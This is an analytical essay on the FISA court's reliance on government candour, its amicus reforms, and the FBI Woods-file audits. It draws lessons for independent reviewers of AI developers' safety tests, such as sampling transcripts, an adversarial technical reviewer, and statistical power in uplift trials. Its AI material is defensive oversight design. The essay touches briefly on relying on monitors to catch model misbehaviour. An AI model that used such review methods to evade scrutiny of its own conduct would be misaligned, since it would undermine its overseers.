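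In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *BR 13-109 Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013), Judge Claire Eagan based her Fourth Amendment analysis on *Smith v. Maryland*, a 1979 Supreme Court decision that people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in the phone numbers they dial. She reasoned that collecting millions of people's records did not change this, because grouping people who each lacked a Fourth Amendment claim could not create one.

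Eagan accepted the government's 2006 argument that the whole collection was relevant under the statute because terrorists used telephones and analysts could not know in advance which records would matter. Congress had not defined "relevant", and she read it as a fairly low standard. She thought the limits on searching the records made up for the low standard, and would not have approved the programme without them.

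Eagan also supported this reading by noting that no telephone company had used its right to challenge an order. Congress had renewed Section 215 in 2011 after the government offered its members a classified report on the programme, so she presumed that Congress had accepted the court's interpretation. She thought it unnecessary to ask how many members had read the report.

Neither is strong evidence. A telephone company has little reason to fight an expensive case over its customers' privacy, and the customers did not know there was anything to challenge. A vote in Congress is evidence that members accepted a secret interpretation only if those who voted knew of it. A second judge, Mary McLaughlin, also heard only from the government. In October she reviewed the question and adopted Eagan's reasoning, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

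The leak made it possible for the ACLU to argue the other side. It sued as a customer of Verizon, the company named in the leaked order. In May 2015 the federal appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 did not authorize the programme. The judges held that records must be relevant to a particular investigation, and that the government was stockpiling them in case they became useful later. They also rejected the idea that Congress had approved an interpretation unknown to the public and to many of its own members. They did not decide whether the programme was constitutional.

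The privacy board had reached the same conclusion about the statute in 2014. In June 2015, Congress ended bulk collection under Section 215, with a six-month transition. The surveillance court wrote that month that it disagreed with the appeals court, whose rulings did not bind it, and let the programme run until the transition ended.

Hearing both sides was probably part of the reason the appeals court reached a different answer. But a district judge who had also heard both sides in the same lawsuit ruled for the government in December 2013, so the legal question was close enough for judges to disagree about it in open court. The one-sided process clearly delayed that disagreement, because for seven years nobody who thought the interpretation was wrong had both the knowledge and the legal standing to say so to a judge.

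### Internet collection and the opinion of 2011

When a court hears only one party, that party has a duty of candour, which requires it to disclose facts that count against it. The surveillance court called this a "heightened duty" and described candour as "fundamental to this Court's effective operation" in *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC*. The government failed to meet this duty in several cases, including the telephone case.

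Under Section 702, the NSA collected some internet traffic "upstream", as it passed through the networks that carry data between providers. The court had approved this on the understanding that the NSA was collecting messages to, from or about its foreign targets. But the NSA's equipment often captured messages in bundles, so one message involving a target could bring in many unrelated ones, including some entirely between people in the United States.

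The government first admitted this in a letter of 2 May 2011, shortly after it had submitted that year's procedures for approval, according to the timeline in emptywheel's *The 2011 Disclosures* (2013). Judge John Bates extended the deadline and asked for more information. Lawfare describes months of written questions, meetings between the court's staff and the Justice Department, and a hearing. The NSA also examined a sample of its upstream collection by hand, which gave the court some evidence besides the government's descriptions.

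In his ruling of 3 October, Bates wrote that what the NSA was collecting was "fundamentally different from what the court had been led to believe", as quoted in Truthdig's *Judge Calls Out Feds for Repeated ‘Misrepresentation’ in Secret FISA Court*. He added in a footnote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme. Another concerned the telephone records. Mother Jones' *Court Slams NSA for “Third Instance in Less Than Three Years”* (2013) notes that the government blacked out the remaining one when it released the opinion.

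Upstream collection supplied only about 9% of the communications the NSA obtained, according to figures in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary. But it brought in tens of thousands of purely domestic messages. According to Georgetown Law's summary of the ruling, Bates held that the NSA's procedures for handling them violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

The NSA had to correct the procedures or stop this part of the collection. It proposed new rules on 31 October, and Bates approved them a month later. A Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court opinion of September 2012 describes the changes. The NSA would separate the bundles most likely to contain domestic messages, permanently mark any it later moved into its main databases, and keep upstream data for two years instead of five. It also took steps to purge older data.

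Of the three cases, this one best supports the court's defenders. Bates spent five months asking questions, found a constitutional violation and obtained substantive changes. But he could begin only after the government wrote to him, and by then the court had approved earlier versions of the programme without understanding how it worked.

### The opinion of 2017

The rules that followed the 2011 opinion prohibited NSA analysts from searching upstream data for information about Americans, such as by entering an American's email address. On 24 October 2016, two days before the court's deadline for ruling on the next set of procedures, the government told the judges that analysts had been running such searches anyway. The NSA's inspector general had found that the problem was widespread in every period examined, according to Lawfare.

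The court held a hearing on 26 October. The NSA had known of the problem for some time but had not mentioned it at a hearing earlier that month. The court attributed the omission to an institutional "lack of candor" and said the searches raised a very serious Fourth Amendment issue.

The court then twice extended its deadline, eventually to 28 April 2017, to learn more about the violations, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications*. The previous year's approval stayed in force, so the collection continued during the six-month inquiry. In March the NSA proposed to stop collecting messages that merely mentioned a target and to delete most of the upstream internet data it already held. Judge Rosemary Collyer approved the revised procedures on 26 April.

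Critics disagreed about how much credit the court deserved. Marcy Wheeler of emptywheel had thought better of the court than most civil libertarians did. She thought it exercised some control over the executive and sometimes applied stricter standards than criminal courts, but she wrote that this ruling had destroyed her trust in it. The NSA made a substantial concession by giving up a form of collection it had defended for years, but did so about five years after promising the court that its analysts would not run such searches.

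In all three cases the judges learned of the problem because the government told them. *FISA Violations*, a summary by critics of the programmes, attributes this to the court having no independent means of checking compliance. A defender could reply that the government did eventually report its own violations, sometimes doing itself considerable harm, which suggests that the duty of candour has some force. But the record contains only the misstatements that someone reported, so nobody can use it to estimate how many went unreported.

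### Lessons for a reviewer of AI tests

A reviewer who reads a developer's account of its own tests is in much the same position as the surveillance court in 2006. The account may be wrong even if nobody is lying. The NSA's lawyer asked colleagues to check the draft, and the agency still misinformed the court for more than two years because no single person understood the whole system. Large AI developers also divide their work. The person who writes the safety report may not have run the tests, and the people who ran them may not know how others trained the model. Anthropic later had to correct its first answer to METR about training pressure on its model's reasoning, and the mistake seems to have been of this kind.

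A signed statement of accuracy would therefore not be enough. In August 2006 a judge asked an NSA witness to affirm that the first report was accurate, but the report was wrong. A reviewer should also ask for the original records and check a random sample. If a developer reports that a model refused 98% of dangerous requests, the reviewer could read 50 of the transcripts to see whether the answers counted as refusals really were refusals. This takes an afternoon, and the developer does not need to know in advance which transcripts the reviewer will choose.

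Regular renewals also help. The surveillance court's short authorizations gave the government repeated chances to correct itself, and in both 2011 and 2016 the government made its disclosure while the court was considering a renewal. An AI reviewer could require a new account for each major version of a model, including a list of every error found in the previous account. A developer would find it harder to reuse an old description if someone had to confirm each part again.

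The reviewers should also write down their reasons the first time they accept a doubtful argument. The surveillance court took seven years to explain its reading of "relevant", and by then it was defending a programme it had renewed dozens of times. For example, if a reviewer accepts that a model is safe because its monitors would catch any misbehaviour, a written opinion lets a later reviewer notice when that is no longer true.

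AI reviewers have some advantages over the surveillance court. A reviewer with access to a model can repeat a developer's test and try a harder one, whereas a judge could not rerun the NSA's collection. AI reviewers also have far fewer cases, and a body that examines 20 models a year can spend weeks on each. It can also test itself by slipping a few deliberately flawed reports into its own workload and counting how many its staff catch, which an approval rate can't show.

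Reviewers also have less reason to defer to a developer. The surveillance court deferred to the executive branch because the executive has both expertise in national security and legal responsibility for it. A developer has the expertise but no comparable public responsibility, and it earns money if the model passes. A government reviewer might still defer to other officials about how dangerous an ability would be in an enemy's hands, and the court's experience is more relevant there.

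The AI reviewer is worse off than the court in other ways. The government's lawyers appear before the same judges repeatedly, and a court can discipline a lawyer who misleads it. A developer that misleads a private reviewer may face only the end of a contract and some bad publicity. The NSA's misstatements also concerned plain matters of fact, such as whether a number met the standard. Much of what a developer tells a reviewer is scientific judgement, for example that its tests would have revealed a dangerous ability if the model had one. Such a judgement can be wrong even when the developer is honest and discloses everything it knows, so the reviewer needs the technical skill to disagree.

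An AI reviewer would also have much less time to get errors corrected. The alert-list problem lasted about 32 months before the government reported it, and developers now replace their models within months. If the reviewer waited for developers to find and report their own errors, many corrections would concern models already withdrawn.

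## Adding an independent opponent to closed hearings

After the telephone-records leak, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, whose amicus provision gave the surveillance court a way to hear from someone other than the government. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021), a study of the first five years, traces the reform to an August 2013 news conference at which President Obama acknowledged the worry that judges who heard only one side might give too little weight to liberty. Amici have helped win at least one important ruling, but the court seldom appoints them and decides which issues they may argue.

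### What the law requires

The court must normally appoint an amicus for a novel or significant legal question, but the U.S. Code lets the court decide which questions qualify. The court can also decline to appoint one by issuing a finding that an appointment is "not appropriate". In any other case, it may appoint an amicus if it wishes, including someone from outside its standing pool.

The judge's duty to appoint an independent opponent is weaker than it sounds. A judge who thinks a case raises nothing novel or significant does not have to give reasons, so nobody can check that decision. The duty also depends on a question of law, so if the FBI misstates the facts about a target, the application may look routine and the judge then has no duty to appoint anyone.

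People in the pool must have expertise in privacy, intelligence collection, communications technology or another useful field. EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* listed twelve of them in 2023. The court now lists ten, including two lawyers who joined in February 2026.

An amicus can see classified material that the court considers relevant only if access is consistent with national security, and the government can withhold anything legally privileged, even if it is relevant. The judge may also speak to the government without the amicus present. An amicus can ask the court to appoint further amici to help, so a lawyer who needs technical advice can request an engineer.

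An amicus who loses in the surveillance court cannot appeal, whereas the government can appeal when a judge denies its application. After an amicus loses, only the surveillance court can send the legal question to the Court of Review, the appeals court above it, so the judges who rejected the amicus's argument decide whether a higher court hears it. They do sometimes refer questions. In 2016 the surveillance court asked the Court of Review whether the government could collect digits that people dial after a call connects, and an amicus argued against the government there and lost.

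### How often the court appoints amici

The figures below come from the yearly reports of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. They start in 2017, when the office began reporting cases in which the government dropped or changed a request after the court said it was considering appointing an amicus.

| Year | Appointments | Findings that an amicus was not appropriate | Requests dropped or changed |
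| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2018 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 2019 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2020 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2021 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

That makes 32 appointments in eight years, during which the court received about 6,050 requests. Fewer than 32 cases had an amicus, because the office counts each person separately and counts the same person again on appeal. The nine appointments in 2018, for example, went to five people.

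Most applications apply settled law to one target, so a low number of appointments does not prove that the court neglects its duty. Outsiders cannot judge this without knowing how many cases raised a new legal question, which the court does not publish. The table shows that the court almost never uses its formal power to decline to appoint an amicus. If it is avoiding amici, it is doing so by deciding that cases are not novel or significant.

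Judging by the last column, the mere prospect of an opponent can change what the government asks for. The emptywheel post *In 2017 the Government Withdrew Three FISA Collection Requests Rather Than Face* (2018) suggested that officials may have been reluctant to share unusual techniques even with a cleared amicus. But the Administrative Office recorded only one of the three requests as denied in full, with another denied in part and the third modified, so the government may have just removed whatever was legally new. Either way, the public did not learn what the government had wanted to do.

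### The 2018 ruling on FBI searches

In 2015 an amicus, Amy Jeffress, argued that the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data for information about Americans were unlawful. Judge Thomas Hogan disagreed and approved the rules. Jeffress had no right to appeal, and the issue did not reach the Court of Review that year.

By the time the issue came back in 2018, Congress had passed a law that January requiring agencies to keep a record of each search term that concerned an American, and the court had learned of serious misuse. In 2017, for example, the FBI had searched for more than 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to its buildings, without first getting the approval its own lawyers had said it needed.

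The FBI proposed to keep a record of all its searches without marking which ones concerned Americans. It argued that sorting them would slow its agents down. The amici replied that the proposal did not satisfy the new law, and that agents should also write down, before reading the results, why they expected a search to produce foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

Judge James Boasberg largely agreed with the amici in October 2018. He held that the FBI's procedures violated the statute and, as agents used them, the Fourth Amendment. The government appealed, and in July 2019 the Court of Review upheld the ruling on record-keeping but did not decide the constitutional question. The FBI then agreed to mark its searches of Americans and to require written reasons before agents looked at the contents.

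The amici deserve some of the credit for Boasberg's ruling, because they gave him a developed argument against the FBI's reading of the law and a practical remedy close to the one he adopted. But the new statute and the reported violations also helped, and he might have ruled the same way without the amici. Jeffress had made a similar case three years earlier, with less to support it, and lost.

The remedy was also less effective than it looked. In a later ruling, summarized by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court noted that agents were mostly choosing their reasons from a prepared list instead of explaining each search. It had found further violations in 2019 and 2020. By then the amici had finished their work, and nobody had asked them to check whether the FBI was following the rule they had helped to obtain. In a 2021 *Yale Law Journal* article, Chin concluded from the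 available record that amici had had a limited effect on privacy and civil liberties, and proposed a permanent special advocate who would oppose the government and also monitor surveillance after the court approved it.

### Cases that no amicus heard

The court did not appoint an amicus for its April 2017 ruling on Section 702, even though it had called the NSA's searches a very serious Fourth Amendment issue. Judge Rosemary Collyer didn't even consider appointing one, according to emptywheel's *USA Freedom Act Booster Misses Opportunity to Note FISC Blew Off USAF* (2017). The official count supports part of this criticism, since it records no appointments that year and no finding that an amicus would be inappropriate. Collyer may have thought she was applying settled law to bad conduct, but an engineer could still have helped by testing whether the NSA's proposed changes would stop the problem.

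Ordinary applications to monitor one person leave a much larger gap. No amicus took part when the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved surveillance of Carter Page, the former Trump campaign adviser, because the applications did not seem to raise a new point of law. Their problems were errors and omissions of fact. The court brought in an outsider only after an inspector general exposed these problems. Its *Order Appointing an Amicus Curiae* (2020) appointed the outsider to help it assess the FBI's plans for making future applications accurate.

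An amicus in the original case might not have found the errors either. The law gives an amicus access to the papers before the court, but the missing facts were in the FBI's files.

### Reforms since 2020

The Page case gave Republicans a reason to support changes that many Democrats already wanted. In May 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 for an amendment by Mike Lee, a Republican, and Patrick Leahy, a Democrat. It would have required the court to appoint an amicus in more kinds of cases, including investigations of political candidates, religious groups and news organizations, unless the court found this inappropriate. It would also have let amici see more documents, raise their own issues and ask for a higher court's review. Lee and Leahy argued that the court could not protect people in such cases if it heard only from the FBI.

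The Justice Department opposed the Senate's changes to the wider surveillance bill, saying they would impair its ability to pursue terrorists and spies. President Trump threatened a veto, House leaders dropped the bill, and the amendment never became law.

Congress passed narrower changes in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024. Early versions of the two main changes appeared in a U.S. House of Representatives (2023) bill. The first requires the court to appoint an amicus when it reviews the procedures for Section 702, unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. The second requires lawyers chosen by the court's presiding judge to review every application that targets an American and write an analysis of its weaknesses. This largely put into law the staff review that Walton had described in 2013. These lawyers advise the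 judge but do not argue against the government.

The 2024 Act also limits amici to the issues the court identifies, although judges were already doing this in practice. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Appointing Amicus Curiae* (2020), for instance, appointed Jeffress to help with "the issues specified herein". In Section 702 cases, the court must, if practicable, choose someone with expertise in both civil liberties and intelligence collection. Such a person can better test the government's claims about its technology, but many people with both kinds of expertise used to work for the government.

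In April 2026 Representative Andy Biggs, a Republican, proposed going further than Lee and Leahy. The table compares current law with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8035* (2026).

| | Law in force | Biggs proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the court must normally appoint | Novel or significant legal questions; Section 702 procedures | Also sensitive investigations, new technology and any application involving an American's activities |
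| Issues | Those the court identifies | The amicus may ask to raise others |
| Documents | What the court considers relevant | Everything filed in the case, plus unredacted copies of relevant rulings |
| Appeal | The court alone decides whether to refer a question | The amicus may ask, and the surveillance court must explain a refusal in writing |

House leaders instead brought a bill to the floor on 29 April that contained nothing on amici and relied mainly on checks inside the executive branch. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, argued that such checks were working. According to the Congressional Record (2026), he said an audit had found 278,000 improper FBI searches of Americans before the 2024 reforms but only 127 in the year after them. Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, answered that the bill left "self-reporting and self-policing" as the only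 protection, after the administration had removed many of the internal watchdogs. Jordan's figures show a large improvement by the FBI's own count, but that count reportedly left out searches made with the filtering tools the court criticized in March.

Another bill (U.S. Congress, 2026), which the Cato Institute posted on its website in June, has a section on changing how the court designates amici. None of these 2026 proposals is known to have become law by early December, so the 2015 provisions and the 2024 changes remain in force. However, the duty to appoint an amicus for Section 702 procedures will cover few new procedures while Section 702 is lapsed.

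### Speed, leaks and cost

The record gives little support to the objection that a stronger amicus would slow urgent surveillance, at least for reviews of whole programmes. Chin found that amici had not substantially interfered with the timely collection of intelligence. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the court appointed amici in July 2024, four days after the government filed new Section 702 procedures, and ruled in September. The law now normally limits the court to 60 days in such cases.

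A slower case in 2021 did little harm to intelligence collection. The government filed in October and the court ruled the following April, after an amicus had argued about a new NSA technique. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court extended the previous year's approval in the meantime and also needed the extra time to examine the FBI's compliance problems. Delay would matter more if an agent needed to start monitoring someone immediately, but emergency powers already let the government begin before a judge rules.

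Every additional person with access to secrets adds some risk of a leak, but amici need clearance, and none is publicly known to have leaked anything. Judge John Bates, writing to Congress for the federal judiciary in January 2014, worried that officials would tell the court less if an opponent were present. That would seriously harm a system that depends on candour, though Bates had complained in 2011 that the government was misleading the court even without an opponent present.

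Bates also expected a full-time advocate to add a lot of work for little benefit in routine cases. This objection has weakened as the caseload has fallen from 1,614 requests in 2017 to 352 in 2024. It still applies in part to the Biggs proposal, which would make appointing an amicus the normal practice even in simple cases involving an American.

Forcing a court to hear an amicus also raises a constitutional objection. The Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts* warns that it could interfere with the court's control of its own proceedings and conflict with the rules on who may appear in federal court. A full right of appeal would be especially open to challenge, because an amicus has no client and has suffered no injury. Letting the amicus request review, with a court deciding whether to grant it, probably reduces that risk.

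### The UK's special advocates

Britain gives the excluded person someone closer to their own lawyer, called a special advocate. This security-cleared barrister represents the person's interests, arguing that the government should disclose more of its secret evidence and then challenging whatever stays closed. Parliament created special advocates in 1997 for immigration cases that involved secret evidence, and in 2013 it extended closed hearings to civil claims more generally.

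The advocate can talk freely with the person excluded from the hearing only before reading the secret material. Afterwards, the advocate needs the court's permission to communicate about the case, and the government can object. The person can still send written messages but usually gets no useful reply. Suppose the secret evidence places a man at a meeting in Leeds on 4 March. He may have been in hospital that day, but without permission the advocate cannot ask him where he was.

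In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that a special advocate could not make up for withholding evidence from a detainee unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. Britain's highest court applied the same principle that year to control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects. The government had to give the suspect at least the essence of the case or stop relying on the material it wanted to keep secret.

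The US amicus has no client to consult and so does not face this problem, but also has nobody to point out what the government has got wrong about a target. An opponent in an AI review would be in a similar position, because the absent party is the public. Outside scientists might recognize a flaw in a test, but the opponent could not show them the test.

Two British practices would help. The opponent could consult outside experts and collect questions to ask before reading anything secret. The review body could publish a short summary of the main issue, such as "whether a trial of this size could detect a doubling in success", so that experts could comment without seeing the results.

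### A technical opponent for AI reviews

A closed AI review should have a cleared technical expert whose job is to find the best case against the developer's conclusion. The review body, not the developer, should appoint this expert for every review. Requiring one only for "novel" models would invite the same unexplained decisions as the surveillance court's rule, and there are few enough frontier models that this limit is unnecessary.

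The opponent would need three rights that an amicus lacks or has only in part. The first is a right to documents, including raw transcripts, abandoned tests and earlier drafts of the safety report. The developer should not decide which documents are relevant, because the Page applications looked sound to anyone who saw only what the FBI had filed.

The second is a right to request further tests. The developer could refuse, but would have to explain why in writing within a few days, and the review body could overrule it. One of an AI reviewer's main advantages over a judge is the chance to rerun a test with better prompts, more attempts or weaker safeguards. An opponent who could only comment on the original results would lose much of that advantage.

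Third, the opponent should be able to record a dissent. The review body could still approve the model, but the dissent would go to whoever makes the release decision and to a legislative committee with the necessary clearance. The public should at least learn that the opponent disagreed and on what general subject. A recorded dissent would partly make up for the lack of an appeal, since a later reviewer could find the argument and see whether events had supported it.

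The opponent should also be free to raise issues that the review body has not identified. If the reviewers ask only about cyberattacks, they may miss that a model can help with biological attacks. The reviewers can still set a deadline to keep the opponent from pursuing every minor doubt.

The familiar objections to an independent opponent apply here, some with more force. Executive Order 14409 gives the government at most 30 days with a model, half the limit for the surveillance court's Section 702 cases, so the opponent would have to start on the first day. Developers would also worry about showing trade secrets to someone who might later join a competitor. The cost is easier to defend. At three weeks per model, reviewing 20 models a year would take 60 weeks of work, which requires fewer than two full-time experts, not counting support staff and the extra tests.

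An opponent paid to object may exaggerate weak points, and a reviewer who hears exaggerated objections every time may start to ignore them. One safeguard is to require the opponent to state how much each objection matters and what evidence would answer it.

### A worked example: the trial that found nothing

Suppose a developer gives 20 novices its model and another 20 only the internet. It reports no significant difference in how many complete a laboratory task and concludes that the model gives no meaningful help, or "uplift". The opponent should ask how likely the trial was to detect uplift if it existed.

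Suppose the model really raises the success rate from 20% to 40%. On average, four people would succeed without it and eight with it, a difference of 20 percentage points. But chance would make the difference vary from one trial to the next. The usual measure of that variation, the standard error, is:

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 20 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 20) ≈ 0.14, or 14 percentage points

At the usual 5% level, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means about 28 percentage points. The observed difference would average 20 points, or four successes against eight, which is too small to be significant. It would exceed 28 points only about 29% of the time, so the trial would usually miss a doubling of the success rate.

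The calculation is approximate, and a stricter test designed for small groups would detect the doubling even less often. The next table repeats the calculation for other group sizes. The last column gives the probability a reviewer should assign to "no uplift" after a non-significant result, assuming the reviewer initially considered "no uplift" and "a doubling" equally likely.

| People per group | Chance of detecting the doubling | Probability of no uplift after a non-significant result |
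| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 17% | 53% |
| 20 | 29% | 57% |
| 40 | 52% | 66% |
| 80 | 81% | 83% |

With 20 people per group, the developer's true statement that it found no significant uplift should move the reviewer's estimate only from 50% to 57%. A rule on candour might not reveal how weak this evidence is, because the developer has not hidden or misstated a fact.

The opponent should put the 29% figure in writing and ask the developer to report the range of effects that fit its data. If the result had been four against eight, that range would run from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 48. The opponent could then request a trial with about 80 people per group, or ask the developer to score partial progress, which usually gives more information per participant than a pass-or-fail score.

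The developer might reasonably reply that a trial with 160 people would take months and that its automated tests also found little danger. The opponent should examine those tests too, since several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they do not share a flaw. If the tests do not settle the matter and there is no time for a larger trial, the opponent should state in the dissent that the developer has not ruled out a doubling. The people deciding on release could still approve the model with stricter safeguards, as Anthropic did when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave meaningful help.

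## Checking what reviewers were told against the files

An independent opponent can show that a developer's evidence is weak, but has to assume the developer reported it correctly unless someone compares the report with the underlying records. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) eventually made that comparison for FBI surveillance applications. Unlike the surveillance court's judges and amici, it could read the FBI's files. It found problems with every application it examined, although supervisors and lawyers had approved them all.

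### The Woods file

In November 2000 the surveillance court raised concerns about errors in 75 FBI counterterrorism applications. The FBI responded in April 2001 with the Woods Procedures, a set of checks meant to make its applications "scrupulously accurate". The Woods file is a folder supposed to prove the facts in an application.

DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes how the FBI checks the facts in a surveillance application. The case agent puts a document in the file to support each factual claim. If the application states that a suspect flew to Vienna on 3 May, the file should contain something like the airline's record. When a claim comes from an informant, the informant's handler must also confirm what the application states about the informant's reliability. The agent signs a form stating that every fact has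 support, and a supervisor reviews the file and signs too. The FBI has to renew its surveillance of an American every 90 days, and the agent is supposed to recheck the old facts each time.

An application can be misleading even if its Woods file is perfect. The file only has to document what the application states, so checking it does not reveal what the application leaves out. For an informant's claims, the agent has to show only that the informant made them, not that they are true.

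### The Carter Page applications

The inspector general's staff examined more than a million documents and conducted over 170 interviews to review the surveillance of Carter Page. DOJ OIG's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) lists 17 significant errors or omissions. Seven were in the first application, from October 2016. The FBI repeated those seven in all three renewals, where the other ten also appeared.

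The FBI suspected Page partly because of his past contacts with Russian intelligence officers. It did not tell the court that another US agency had approved him as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, or that he had told that agency about some of those contacts. A Justice Department lawyer had asked about Page's relationship with the agency, and the FBI agent on the case had replied that it was "dated" and "outside scope", although the agency had already given the FBI the correct dates.

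In 2017 an FBI supervisor wanted a definite answer before signing the last renewal. An FBI lawyer inserted the words "not a source" into an email from the other agency and forwarded it to the supervisor, who then signed.

The applications also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer whom a research firm had hired to look into Donald Trump's ties to Russia. The FBI told the court that Steele's earlier information had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". Steele's handler told the inspector general that most of it was uncorroborated and that none of it had been used in criminal proceedings. The FBI later interviewed Steele's main source, who contradicted parts of his reports. In the next two renewal applications, the FBI described this source as "truthful and cooperative" and did not mention the contradictions.

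A proper check of the Woods file should have caught the claim about Steele's record, because the handler had never approved it. It would probably have missed Page's work with the other agency, which the application did not mention. Even a wider check could have failed if the checker had relied on the FBI's altered copy of the email. For a fact that important, a checker should get the document directly from whoever wrote it.

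Several senior officials read the first application, which received more scrutiny than usual, but this did not help much because the draft was based on what the agents had chosen to pass on. The inspector general found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to seek surveillance, but did not get satisfactory explanations for the errors. The department later concluded that at least two of the four applications had lacked probable cause.

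### The audit of 29 applications

The Page case might have been exceptional, so the inspector general began a wider audit. The auditors visited eight FBI field offices and chose 29 of the more than 700 applications to monitor Americans that those offices had submitted over five years. They tried to match each stated fact to a document in the Woods file.

The inspector general, Michael Horowitz, published the early results in March 2020 in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020). He reported that the FBI could not find four of the files and did not know whether three of them had ever existed. The auditors found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all 25 other applications, with an average of about 20 per application and about 65 in the worst.

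The FBI and the department already had evidence of similar problems from their own accuracy reviews. The auditors read 34 reports from these reviews, covering 42 applications. The reports recorded about 390 issues in 39 of the applications, and the reviewers had classed none of the issues as material. The field offices had known in advance which applications would be checked, so they had time to gather missing documents. FBI headquarters had never analysed the results to see how well the Woods Procedures were working.

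FBI lawyers then rechecked all 29 applications, and by September 2021 the total had reached 418 failures to follow the procedure. Of these failures, 209 were errors that the department had reported to the court, in 27 of the applications. The auditors counted another 209 statements that lacked adequate support in the Woods file, though the FBI later found evidence for them elsewhere.

A nationwide inventory covered more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020. The auditors worked out from the FBI's paperwork that at least 183 Woods files had been missing or incomplete. The FBI did not give the court this number. It reported in November 2020 that it had accounted for all its files. It counted a file as accounted for even if a field office had only just rebuilt it.

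### The argument over materiality

In August 2020 the department announced that it had found only two material errors and that neither invalidated the court's approval. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Assistant Attorney General for National Security John C. Demers* argues that this finding, together with the FBI's reforms, should "instill confidence" in its use of surveillance. It also objects that the auditors had not let the FBI look for evidence outside the Woods files. In October the department raised its count to four material errors but maintained that none had affected a finding of probable cause.

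The FBI defines a fact as material if it is relevant to whether there is probable cause. The table shows how the department classified the 209 errors, with an example of each type from the 2021 audit.

| Type of error | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material | 4 | Presented remarks that the target made to provoke the police as support for an organization |
| Differs from the source document | 93 | Named a country on a different continent from the one in the file |
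| Wrong date | 42 | Dated a records check November 2015 instead of July 2015 |
| Typographical | 38 | Quoted "I'll be ready" as "will be ready" |
| No supporting document | 17 | Claimed without evidence that a source's information came from the suspect's family |
| Wrong source | 15 | Attributed an informant's report to social media |

Most of the department's objections are right. The FBI counted about 2,651 factual claims in the first 14 applications it rechecked and flagged 64 of them, or 2.4%. A wrong date for a records check would rarely change a judge's decision. The objection about evidence outside the files was also fair, since the FBI found support there for half of the 418 items.

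Some of the non-material errors look serious. In the example about the wrong continent, the application placed the target in the country whose spying the FBI was worried about. The department was also judging its own applications when it decided which errors would have mattered to the court. FBI field staff had at first dismissed 30 errors that were later confirmed, and had called one of the material omissions "subjective". The four material errors were in three of the 29 applications, or about one in ten.

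The auditors also did not set out to find omitted facts, which were a large part of the problem in the Page case. A low count of material errors is therefore weak evidence that the applications gave the court a fair picture.

### What a sample can establish

The auditors used a "judgmental" sample, meaning they picked the 29 applications to cover offices of different sizes and a realistic mix of terrorism and espionage cases, rather than drawing them at random. They warned that the results could not be generalized to other applications. The pandemic made it hard to travel and to work with classified files, so they did not enlarge the sample.

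A random sample would have supported firmer conclusions. If a share *p* of files is defective and a reviewer picks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one defective file is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5% of files are defective and the reviewer picks 29, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁹, or about 77%.

| Share of files defective | Chance that 29 random files include a defective one | Files needed for a 95% chance |
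| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 25% | 299 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 10% | 95% | 29 |
| 20% | 99.8% | 14 |

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 29 randomly chosen files can be fairly confident that less than about 10% of all the files are defective, but cannot rule out a defect rate of 5%. These figures assume that the collection of files is large and that the reviewer recognizes any defect they see.

Small samples are much better at exposing a common problem than at ruling out a rare one. If the auditors had chosen files at random, finding problems in all 25 available files would have implied, with 95% confidence, that at least 89% of such files had problems. But even with random selection, finding material errors in three of 29 applications would have been consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 27%.

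The missing files show the risk of generalizing from a sample chosen by judgment. Four of the 29 files (14%) were missing, but the national inventory listed only about 2.6% of files as missing or incomplete. If that was the true rate, a random sample of 29 would include four or more such files less than 1% of the time. Either the auditors' selection was unusual or the inventory undercounted. An undercount is plausible because the inventory relied on the field offices' own reports, and the auditors called its result a minimum.

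The audit was still worth doing because it showed that the procedure had failed in all eight offices. The auditors are unlikely to have simply picked bad cases, since earlier internal reviews found problems in 39 of 42 applications even though the field offices had time to prepare.

### What the court ordered and what changed

The surveillance court responded quickly to both sets of findings. In December 2019 it ordered the government to explain how it would make FBI applications accurate and complete. The court appointed an amicus to assess the answer. The amicus found the FBI's plans insufficient, and the government added to them. In April 2020, four days after Horowitz's memorandum, the court ordered the department to determine whether the 29 applications contained material errors and whether any of those errors invalidated the court's approvals. It also required progress reports on the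 missing files.

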